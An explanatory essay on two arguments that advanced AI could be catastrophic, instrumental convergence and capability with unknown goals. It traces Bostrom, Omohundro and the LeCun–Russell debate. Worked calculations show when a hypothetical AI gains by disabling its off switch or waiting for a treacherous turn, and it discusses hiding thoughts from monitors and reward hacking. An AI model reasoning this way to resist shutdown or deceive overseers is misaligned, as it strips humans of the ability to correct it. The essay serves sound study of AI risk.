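# Two arguments that advanced AI would be catastrophic: instrumental convergence, and superior capability with unknown goals

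## The two arguments in outline

Some researchers and philosophers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. They make two arguments for this, and one example can introduce both. Suppose a company trains an AI system to discover medicines. The system turns out to be better than any human at science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and thousands of copies run at once. The company hoped the system would care about patients, but nobody can tell whether it does.

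The argument from instrumental convergence is that we should fear this system because it will want control, whatever its goals are. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, has plenty of energy, money and computers, and faces nobody able to interfere. Humans need many of the same resources and can switch the system off, so a system capable of taking control would have a reason to do so at our expense, even if it bore us no ill will. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that values only paperclips and uses everything, including people, to make them.

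The other argument, from capability and unknown goals, is that the system can beat us and we do not know its goals. Its makers could not reliably choose those goals, and they cannot find out what they are afterwards. If the goals clash with human welfare and the system acts on them, humans will probably lose. Building the system is therefore dangerous in itself, even if we have no idea what it would do.

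People who worry about AI use both arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, divides speakers' reasoning into chains of steps. In 14 chains, from 12 speakers, a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals displaces humanity, often after developing subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. In 6 chains, from 4 speakers, the danger comes mainly from the gap in intelligence, which exposes humans to catastrophe because they cannot control, negotiate with or contest a far more capable AI.

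### Agents, goals and expected value

In this debate, an agent is anything that selects its actions to bring about some outcomes and avoid others, whether or not it has feelings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, uses the chess program Stockfish as its example in *The Problem* (2025). If an obstacle blocks its plan, Stockfish switches to another that leads towards a win. Saying that Stockfish "wants" to win describes this persistence and does not imply an inner life.

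A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain instrumental convergence with the example of drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes self-preservation among these shared instrumental goals. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals. If this is right, observers may be able to predict part of what a very intelligent AI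 will do while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

Decision theory offers a way to make this exact. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a higher number means that the agent prefers that outcome. To find the expected value of an action, one multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

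EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P* is probability and *U* is the utility function. An expected-value maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, dates the use of this model in the field to the 2000s.

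Suppose the medicine-finding system is a maximiser of this sort, and its utility function counts the medicines it finds. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 10% chance that its operators stop it after 10 medicines and a 90% chance that it runs on and finds 1,000. The expected value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 901. If it tries to disable the switch, there is a 1% chance that the operators catch it and stop it at 10, and the expected value is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 990.1. This is higher, so the system tries to disable the switch. The calculation would be the same if the system counted paperclips or theorems instead of medicines, which is the intuition behind instrumental convergence.

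Other changes do affect the result. If the system were clumsy and its operators had an even chance of catching it, disabling the switch would be worth only 505, and the system would do better to behave. It would also do better to behave if it disliked defiance enough to value every outcome in which it had defied its operators at 200 less, because disabling the switch would then be worth 790.1. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the result depends on how capable the agent is and on what else it cares about.

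### What training puts into an AI, and what it leaves out

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). These functions often contain many billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers design the function's general layout and the procedure for adjusting the numbers, but they do not choose the numbers directly.

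Training does that in roughly two stages. In pre-training, engineers feed the network an enormous amount of human text, and the network predicts what comes next at each point. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any passage and has learned a great deal about the world and the people who wrote the text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the values of language models mostly to those writers.

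Further training, called post-training, turns this text predictor into a system that carries out tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe as a loop. The system attempts a task and receives a score, called a reward, and the procedure modifies the system so that it will do the task better next time. The designer never specifies how to do the task. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as testing whether a piece of code runs.

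No one writes a goal into the network. A programmer who builds a simple game-playing program by hand can point to the line that assigns a value to winning, but a trained network is a file of numbers with no such line. The reward does not reveal the goal either, because engineers used it to adjust the network, and several different goals could have earned the same score. For example, a system rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests might come to want programs that work, programs that pass tests, or the approval of whoever is checking. As long as those three coincide during training, engineers cannot tell from the scores which one the system has acquired, or whether "goal" is a good word for what it has acquired.

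MIRI accordingly describes modern AIs as "grown" rather than designed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is far more hopeful than MIRI about the outcome, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he too compares training to growing something.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. MIRI divides it into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right goal, and developers fail at it if they reward an AI for passing tests when they want working programs. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the AI to have the chosen goal. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from the intended ones in a way that matters to people. The difference has to matter because not every unintended goal would be catastrophic. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives the example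 of an AI that values humans drinking green tea slightly too much.

Developers still do not understand most of the mechanisms inside the AI systems they train, which limits their ability to inspect a finished network and correct whatever is wrong. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers in a network do, has made some progress. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) bases its argument on this lack of understanding alone. An AI's goals are inscrutable when people cannot predict them from its training or cannot read them from its internals. The argument from capability and unknown goals depends on the AI's goals being inscrutable, but the argument from instrumental convergence does not.

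### Where the arguments differ

| | Instrumental convergence | Capability and unknown goals |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | A pattern of behaviour: the AI gathers resources, avoids shutdown and seeks control | No particular behaviour, only grave danger if the AI's goals turn out badly |
| What it assumes about the AI's mind | It pursues lasting goals by whatever means work best, and nothing else it values outweighs the gain from power | It acts effectively and persistently on goals of some kind, which its makers can neither reliably choose nor read |
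| What would count against it | Capable AIs that could seize power, would gain by it, and consistently leave it alone | A dependable way to set an AI's goals and check them, or good grounds for thinking that humans could always contain it |

The paperclip maximiser illustrates the difference between the two arguments. Everyone knows exactly what its goal is, but it is still deadly because of what making paperclips gives it reason to do. Amodei imagines cases of the opposite kind. For example, an AI might conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat all the other players, and so try to exterminate humanity. Nobody would have predicted this by reasoning that power is useful. The danger comes from a strange belief that the AI's developers failed to foresee, combined with the AI's ability to act on it.

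The argument from instrumental convergence predicts more than the other argument, so it has to assume more. It requires an AI that reasons from ends to means over long periods, and some reason to think that intelligence will not bring good values with it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies that reason as the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power.

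The argument from capability and unknown goals assumes less about the AI's mind than instrumental convergence does. It applies even to an AI with many competing motives, some learned from human writing, as long as the AI acts coherently enough to do great harm. But it depends on how likely unknown goals are to be harmful. If goals that nobody reliably chose nearly always turned out to be harmless, our ignorance of them would hardly matter. MIRI holds that most possible goals would be very bad for us. Amodei makes the weaker claim that misalignment has a real and measurable probability. Both claims support caution, but only MIRI's supports expecting disaster.

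The same evidence can also affect the two arguments differently. If researchers learned to read an AI's goals perfectly and found that it had vast long-term ambitions and no concern for people, its goals would no longer be unknown, but the case for expecting it to seek power would be stronger. If AI systems behaved impeccably for years, that would be direct evidence against the prediction of power-seeking, provided that the systems had real opportunities to seize power and knew it. It would be weaker evidence about what they want, since an AI waiting for a better opportunity would also behave impeccably.

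### What they share

Both arguments depend on AI being able to overpower humanity. Bales and colleagues list three ways AI systems might gain that much power: they might be far more capable than the cleverest humans, a great many of them might work together, or people might hand them power because they are useful. The standard term for the most extreme case is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" combines the first two, with millions of copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

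Both arguments also require a conflict between the AI's goals and ours. An AI that could overpower us but wanted what we want would be very good for us. The conflict need not be obvious from the goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but they would compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

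### One argument or two

Many defenders combine the two arguments into one. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, begins with the thought that creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire", and adds that this is especially dangerous because such agents would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power over humans if their objectives were flawed. MIRI's essay argues that developers cannot instil the right goals, that an AI with the wrong goals will want resources and control, and that a superintelligent AI will get them. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* likewise makes the difficulty of averting instrumental pressures one of its five premises. On this view, an AI's goals are likely to be wrong because we don't know what they are, and instrumental convergence would make wrong goals fatal.

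Others separate the two arguments. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) has separate entries for competent agents with the wrong goals, for AI as a "second species" that comes to dominate humans, and for powerful systems whose workings nobody understands, though it acknowledges that some people will consider such arguments equivalent. Amodei goes further and accepts only one of the two. He does not think that training must produce an AI that seeks power, and he considers the reasoning for that conclusion full of hidden assumptions. He worries instead about "the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability", which he thinks is dangerous enough without a specific account of how things would go wrong.

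## From 2003: the paperclip maximiser and the case for catastrophe by default

The reasoning that Amodei considers full of hidden assumptions developed between 2003 and 2014, mainly in the work of Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It began as part of a warning against imagining AI as a kind of person. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) listed ways a superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions, including that its motives need not resemble ours. Its only goal could be to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, but it could equally be to make as many paperclips as possible and to resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal.

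Bostrom returns to the paperclip example later in the paper. Well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rivals able to stop it. Even if its makers confined it to an isolated computer with only a text link to the outside world, it might talk them into letting it out. He still thought the overall risk would be lowest if people developed superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, because it might protect humanity from other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war.

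The paper explains why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. It says much less about why an AI with some other harmless-sounding goal would also be dangerous, which Omohundro later explained.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007; published in a conference volume in 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In his talk at the conference, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

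The argument starts from self-improvement. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient will do better at everything it does afterwards, so almost any goal gives it a reason to modify itself. But a modification that accidentally changed its goals would ruin everything it did from then on, judged by its current goals. The system would therefore try to work out exactly what its goals are, write them as a utility function, and protect that function from interference before changing anything else.

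It would also try to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such an agent could drive between the three cities for ever, using up time and energy without ending up better off. According to a theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, an agent can rule out this kind of loss only by behaving as if it maximised expected value. Omohundro inferred that self-improving systems would come closer to behaving this way even if nobody had built them to.

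This is an ambitious claim, because it would mean that engineers could end up with an expected-value maximiser without intending to. Bostrom was more cautious in his 2012 paper. He argued that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies, and saves the effort of resolving them, if it refuses to bet or does not expect to meet anyone who will exploit them. He also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist, and people can have a goal, such as filing a tax return, without feeling any urge to pursue it.

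### Five goals that serve almost any other

Bostrom's paper distinguishes two theses that the chess robot example combines. The orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals, depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Perhaps this indifference is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his suffering to fall on Tuesdays. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving an AI any chosen goal would be easy in practice. Critics would later object that a truly intelligent machine would recognise a foolish goal and not pursue it.

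Bostrom lists five goals that, under the instrumental convergence thesis, minds with very different final goals would share. The first is self-preservation. For software, this may not require keeping any particular machine or program running, because an agent that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears. An AI might even accept being shut down if it expected its programmers to replace it with a successor with similar goals.

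Bostrom considers the preservation of goals more fundamental than survival, because such an agent needs something with its goals to go on acting, even if the agent itself does not. An agent judges its options by what it wants now. If it wants paperclips, it will prefer to keep wanting them, because a future in which it wants staples instead will contain fewer paperclips. The same reasoning would protect good goals. In 2003 Bostrom compared a friendly superintelligence to a true friend, who cares about you and also wants to go on caring.

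There are exceptions. An agent whose mind others can inspect might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, because nobody would make a deal with it otherwise. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a related example, in which an agent makes its threats credible by coming to want revenge even when revenge harms the agent itself, and letting its enemies see this. People also sometimes change their values on purpose. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, without yet feeling that love.

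The third goal on the list is self-improvement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever the decisions are about. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopaedia entry from an online forum where people discuss AI risk, applies this to the standard example and says the machine would make itself more intelligent only because that would produce more paperclips. But intelligence takes resources, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. He expects the desire for more intelligence to be strongest in an agent with almost unlimited ambitions and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since being first might let it shape the whole future.

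The fourth goal is better technology, which lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. A system searching for medicines could use better laboratories, and a paperclip maximiser could use better factories. Here too, the agent would have to weigh the benefit against the time and resources that development takes. Bostrom adds that even a singleton, his term for an agent with no serious rivals that can decide policy for the whole world, might choose not to develop some technologies, such as those that would make rebellion easier.

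The last goal is resources. With good enough technology, matter and energy can become computers, backup systems, defences or almost anything else. Bostrom thinks that even a machine with no social status to worry about might not be satisfied with modest means, contrary to a common assumption, because expansion would become so much easier. A single spacecraft able to build copies of itself could begin settling much of the observable universe, so expansion might be worthwhile even if each extra star were worth very little to the agent. An AI that cared only about what happened on one small patch of ground could still use the rest of the galaxy to defend it.

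Not every agent would be in this position. Without easy ways to get and use resources, an agent may spend more on expansion than it gains. Competitors may also have taken everything within a latecomer's reach. Bostrom admits that the presence of other superintelligences would complicate the analysis in ways nobody fully understands. Some final goals also don't fit the pattern. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible.

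### When disabling the off switch pays

Bostrom gives a reason to pursue each of these goals, but an agent also has to weigh the downsides of trying and the chance of success. The off switch is the clearest case. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, responds to the reassurance that "We can always unplug it!" Omohundro argues that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no chess. His shortest version of the argument is in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He reports that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

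The logic is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out the chance of failure, which changed the result for the medicine-finding system. An example with paperclips shows how good an AI's chances have to be. Suppose an AI expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if its operators leave it running, and there is a 10% chance that they will switch it off before it has made any. If it does nothing about the switch, it can expect

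0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 paperclips.

Now suppose the AI can disable the switch, using time and materials that would otherwise make 1,000 paperclips. If the attempt is certain to succeed, the AI will make 999,000 paperclips, so it should go ahead.

But the operators might catch it. Let the attempt succeed with probability *p*, and suppose that failure means certain shutdown and no paperclips at all. Disabling the switch is then worth *p* × 999,000, which is more than 900,000 only if

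p > 900,000 / 999,000 ≈ 0.901.

Even an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would do better to leave the switch alone if it had an 85% chance of getting away with tampering.

More generally, when disabling the switch takes little effort, the AI gains by trying only if its chance of success is higher than the chance that its operators would have left it running. If the operators had a 50% chance of switching it off, it would need a chance of success above 50%. If they were certain to switch it off, any chance of success would be enough. A firm plan to shut an AI down therefore gives it more reason to resist than a tentative one, if it knows about the plan and its operators can't make resistance hopeless.

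The probability *p* depends largely on the capability gap, the difference between what the AI and the humans opposing it can achieve. A weak paperclip maximiser would behave itself, but a very strong one with the same goals would not. So the argument from instrumental convergence already relies on the capability half of the argument from capability and unknown goals. This fits Bostrom's 2012 account, in which an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits, but its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected more digits from destroying them.

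### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned these ideas into an argument about what would probably happen. Its central steps are these:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination.
2. Its final goal could be almost anything, and unless its makers make a special effort, it may well be something simple that has nothing to do with human welfare.
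3. For most such goals, it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself and its goals.
4. Humans could threaten it. Their bodies also consist of useful atoms, and they depend on many other resources that it could put to use.
5. So a plausible default outcome of creating superintelligence is that humanity quickly becomes extinct.

"Default" here means what would happen without a successful effort to prevent it. Bostrom says that the reasoning leaves some points unresolved. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reduces the premises to three: superpower, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. In Betz's version, all superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many resources as possible, "no matter what their final goals". That is stronger than what Bostrom wrote, and it makes the orthogonality premise look unnecessary,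 because if every goal led to the same behaviour, it would not matter which one the AI had.

People already use the resources that an AI would want. An AI that valued human welfare might also want energy and computers, but it would have no reason to take the farmland that feeds people, because it would want that land used to feed them. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have a reason to build factories there instead. The second premise is meant to show that the first kind of AI is unlikely.

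Bostrom supports the first premise by arguing that a system good at AI research can make itself better at AI research, so the first project to reach this point might leave everyone else behind before they could react. In 2003 he had suggested that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence could take days rather than years. A slower transition would make the premise much less likely, because several projects might then have comparable systems, and none could ignore the others or the human institutions around it. Humans might still lose out in that case, but for a different reason than the one the argument gives.

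The orthogonality thesis is not enough to establish the second premise, because it implies only that an intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. Bostrom adds that it is far easier to build a machine that values calculating pi than one that values human flourishing. This is convincing if programmers have to write the goal in code, since they know how to define pi but not flourishing. The argument is weaker for neural networks, whose developers do not write a goal at all, because the difficulty of expressing a goal in code is little guide to whether training on human text will produce it. The premise may still be true of such systems, but defending it would require a different argument.

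Bostrom argues that the third premise holds even if an AI's goal is modest. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips and which places no value on any more. It builds a factory and makes the million, but it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its memory might be faulty. So it counts again, inspects every paperclip, and builds more computers to look for errors it has overlooked. The same happens if the goal is to make exactly one million, or any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000, because some doubt remains and more resources could reduce it.

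How much this proves depends on whether the AI cares about anything else. Suppose success is worth 1 and the AI is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded. More checking can then add at most one millionth to the expected value. An AI with no objection to taking over the solar system would do it for that gain, but one that values leaving the rest of the world undisturbed at even slightly more than one millionth would stop. Bostrom acknowledges this exception for AIs whose goals penalise large effects on the world. He also considers an AI that accepts the first plan with at least a 95% chance of success, but objects that the first plan it thinks of is not guaranteed to be modest.

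Bostrom argues that developers could not rely on testing to catch a dangerous system before release, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. He explains it in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. An unfriendly AI that understood its situation would behave well in order to be released, and would keep cooperating until humans could no longer stop it. For years, people would have seen cleverer systems cause fewer accidents, and would reasonably have concluded that cleverer systems are safer. That conclusion would hold until the treacherous turn, then fail completely.

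The off-switch calculation shows why waiting can be the best plan. Suppose our paperclip maximiser has a 50% chance of disabling the switch today, but expects to have a 99% chance in a year, with a 2% risk that its operators switch it off in the meantime. Trying now is worth 499,500 paperclips and never trying is worth 900,000. Waiting a year and then trying is worth 0.98 × 0.99 × 999,000, or about 969,000, not counting any paperclips it makes during that year.

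If this is right, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it seems, though how much weaker depends on the tests. Suppose researchers think a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If every dangerous system would pass their test, they learn nothing from a pass. If the test would expose half of the dangerous ones, a pass lowers the probability of danger from one half to one third. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to see through such tests, and even to hide incriminating thoughts from programmers monitoring its mind. This prediction is less plausible for the first AI to consider deceiving anyone than for one far beyond human intelligence.

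He also thought that people would have no second chance if an AI took over the world, whereas a company can learn from a failed product. The book therefore discusses in advance how people could control a superintelligence. As Betz reconstructs the answer, restricting what the AI can do is unreliable, because it is likely to see ways round the restrictions that we don't, and only shaping what it wants has a chance of preventing a takeover.

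### What the paperclips were for

Bostrom offered the paperclip maximiser as a thought experiment, not a prediction. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an encyclopaedia-style entry, explains that paperclips suit the purpose because anyone is unlikely to build such a machine, and because they carry no emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A reader who imagines an AI destroying humanity to win a war may blame the war. With paperclips, the reader can blame only the AI's combination of great ability and indifference to us. When *Superintelligence* came out, Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported Bostrom's complaint that people picture superintelligent machines as especially clever maths nerds and assume that a disaster would need a villain to program them for conquest.

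On one reading, the machine has the goal of making paperclips because somebody tells it to make them and it takes the order too literally. Chen's summary fits this reading: "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." So does the version in *Superintelligence*, where a factory's AI is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In one of several similar cases in the book, an AI told to make its sponsor happy puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. It may understand perfectly well that the sponsor meant something else, but its goal is to make the sponsor happy, not to do what the sponsor had in mind.

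On the other reading, nobody asks for paperclips. The developers are trying to make an AI for a quite different purpose, and it ends up valuing something worthless that none of them had thought of. The 2003 paper is consistent with both readings. It describes a machine that resists any change to its arbitrary goal, but does not specify who gave it that goal. The later passage blames a mistake by the programmers and warns people to be careful what they wish for.

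The two readings correspond roughly to failures of outer and inner alignment, and Bales and colleagues give a small real example of each. In the first, developers rewarded an AI for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race. In the second, researchers trained an AI to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, but it kept collecting them where there were no monsters and shields were useless.

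Yudkowsky's statements over the years fit both readings. In a 2013 passage that John Danaher quotes in an essay for IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who share almost all human values but are much less easily bored. They might spend most of their computing power replaying a single perfect experience with slightly different colours. The example is about how little has to be missing from a set of values for the result to be worthless, and it would apply however the omission came about. Conn (2016) reported in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* that Yudkowsky, at a conference that year, compared an AI running amok to the broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life. The broom is told to fetch water and fetches far too much, so this comparison favours the literal reading.

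He has since said that he intended the other lesson, in which humans give the AI some different goal and its internal processes settle on one that seems completely arbitrary to them. He now prefers to talk about tiny molecular "squiggles", partly because nobody would think a company had ordered them. If the problem is a badly worded order, better wording could help, as could an AI that acts on what people mean, but even perfect wording might not prevent the disaster if the AI never adopts the goal it is given.

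## From 2015: the objections that AI would not want power or would know better

Several prominent scientists found the paperclip maximiser absurd on either reading. Some argued that a machine would not want power unless someone gave it that desire. Others argued that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would understand what its makers had meant, or would work out for itself that making paperclips does not justify conquest.

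### The coffee robot

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, argued in Scientific American that machines would not want power. Their article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, compared intelligence to horns or claws, which help an animal get what it wants but do not determine what it wants. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because humans descend from primates whose intelligence won them social rank. Orangutans are also highly intelligent, but they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. AI never went through natural selection, so in their view it has no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals we set.

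The article comes close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since it also treats intelligence as a means that can serve any goal. It gives a good reason to doubt that an AI would want power for its own sake. But Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that an AI would want power as a means to other goals, and the article does not discuss that possibility.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, raised it when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and *LessWrong* readers later discussed it. Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with fixed probabilities, and some situations bring a reward. In it, a robot receives a reward only for fetching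 coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Let the reward be 1 and let ε be the probability that the human switches the robot off. If the button always works and costs nothing to press, the robot's two plans have these expected values:

Fetch the coffee straight away: 1 − ε

Press the button, then fetch the coffee: 1

Pressing the button is better whenever ε is above zero, however small. The robot disables the human even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a wish to survive.

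The coffee robot example proves that self-preservation can follow from a goal that has nothing to do with survival. In an interview with *Vanity Fair*, Russell had accused LeCun of repeatedly denying this. Russell also said in the interview that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. The example cannot prove that broader claim, because it involves one agent with one goal in circumstances that Russell chose. Mathematicians later tried to establish how many goals give an agent a reason to preserve itself.

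The example also does not show that a real robot would press the button. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty *c* from the robot's reward if it harms the human. Pressing is then worth 1 − *c*, so the robot will press only if *c* is smaller than ε. If there is a 1% chance that the human will interfere, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to make the robot leave the human alone. LeCun made essentially this reply. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and he compared it to building a car without brakes.

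Zador objected that disabling people would also be risky, because they might retaliate. This is the chance of failure that decided the off-switch calculation. He added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have countless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. If LeCun's penalty covers only harm to the human, the robot loses nothing by building the force field. The designers could penalise that too, but the robot might find another way to stay on. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many such exceptions to write them all down.

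### Could people correct the mistake?

LeCun also replied that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a robot with a single errand, unless it keeps checking that the errand is finished, as Bostrom's AI does with its million paperclips. But the robot still has that interest if a human tries to intervene before the coffee arrives, and much of the work people want from AI, such as running a business, has no natural end.

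LeCun's better reply was that designers do not have to foresee every problem, because they can change the objective when a problem appears. He compared this to parents teaching children and governments passing laws to restrain companies, and argued that changing a machine should be easier because engineers can alter its objective directly. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

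Russell thought this proved the opposite, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of users, which LeCun had said only a stupid person would do. LeCun considered the story unremarkable, because new technologies always have faults and engineers fix them, as they did when early jetliners lost their wings.

Both of them have a point, but Facebook's software could not resist the change. An AI that understood its situation and wanted to keep its current goal would have a reason to resist, as Bostrom had argued in 2012. LeCun came close to accepting that this was the issue. He suggested that everyone might agree that designers cannot predict all the effects of an objective and must be able to update it. The remaining disagreement, he said, was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective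 that was "(somehow) un-modifiable".

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity's survival was at stake. If so, the two sides could disagree about what to do even if they agreed on the probability.

LeCun also suggested building a second AI solely to stop rogue machines, and claimed that it would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Bengio pointed out that the defender might be misaligned too, so the suggestion works only if developers can align it. That might be easier than aligning a general-purpose AI, but nobody in the debate showed that it was.

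Near the end, LeCun objected that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective". Part of this objection is outdated now that some AI agents devise their own strategies, but the rest is still important. Russell's robot pursues its reward by definition, but a trained network may not pursue the objective that engineers used to train it, or any single objective.

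LeCun has kept to his position. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects future systems to have guardrails that make them safe by construction, and that he compares the risk to that of flying. In 2019, Bengio thought it was reasonable to hope for a solution, but not certain that there would be one. Globethics' *Safety vs Innovation?* describes him as seriously concerned that AI systems may outsmart human oversight.

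### Would a cleverer machine have better goals?

Unlike LeCun and Zador, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that intelligence does bring goals with it, and that this makes the catastrophe unlikely. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) discusses another of Russell's examples, a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to eliminate the human population. She objects that this machine is supposed to surpass every human in general wisdom and social skills, yet lacks the common sense to see that people who want a stable climate also want to be alive.

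Mitchell doubts that such a mind is possible. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that even our apparent biases may be part of what makes us generally intelligent. An AI with general intelligence would develop its objectives along with its other qualities, through living in human society, and its common sense and values would moderate its goals. Mitchell admits that she cannot prove this.

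Mitchell assumes that a machine able to outwit humanity would understand what a request meant, and that it would also care. The first assumption is surely right, and defenders of the argument can accept it, as Bostrom did in his example of the AI that puts electrodes in its sponsor's brain. The second needs separate support, because it is possible to understand what people want without caring about it, as a confidence trickster does.

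Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue for something like that claim in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reduce the standard argument to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control is about general intelligence, which is what humans have, only more of it. The premise about goals is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

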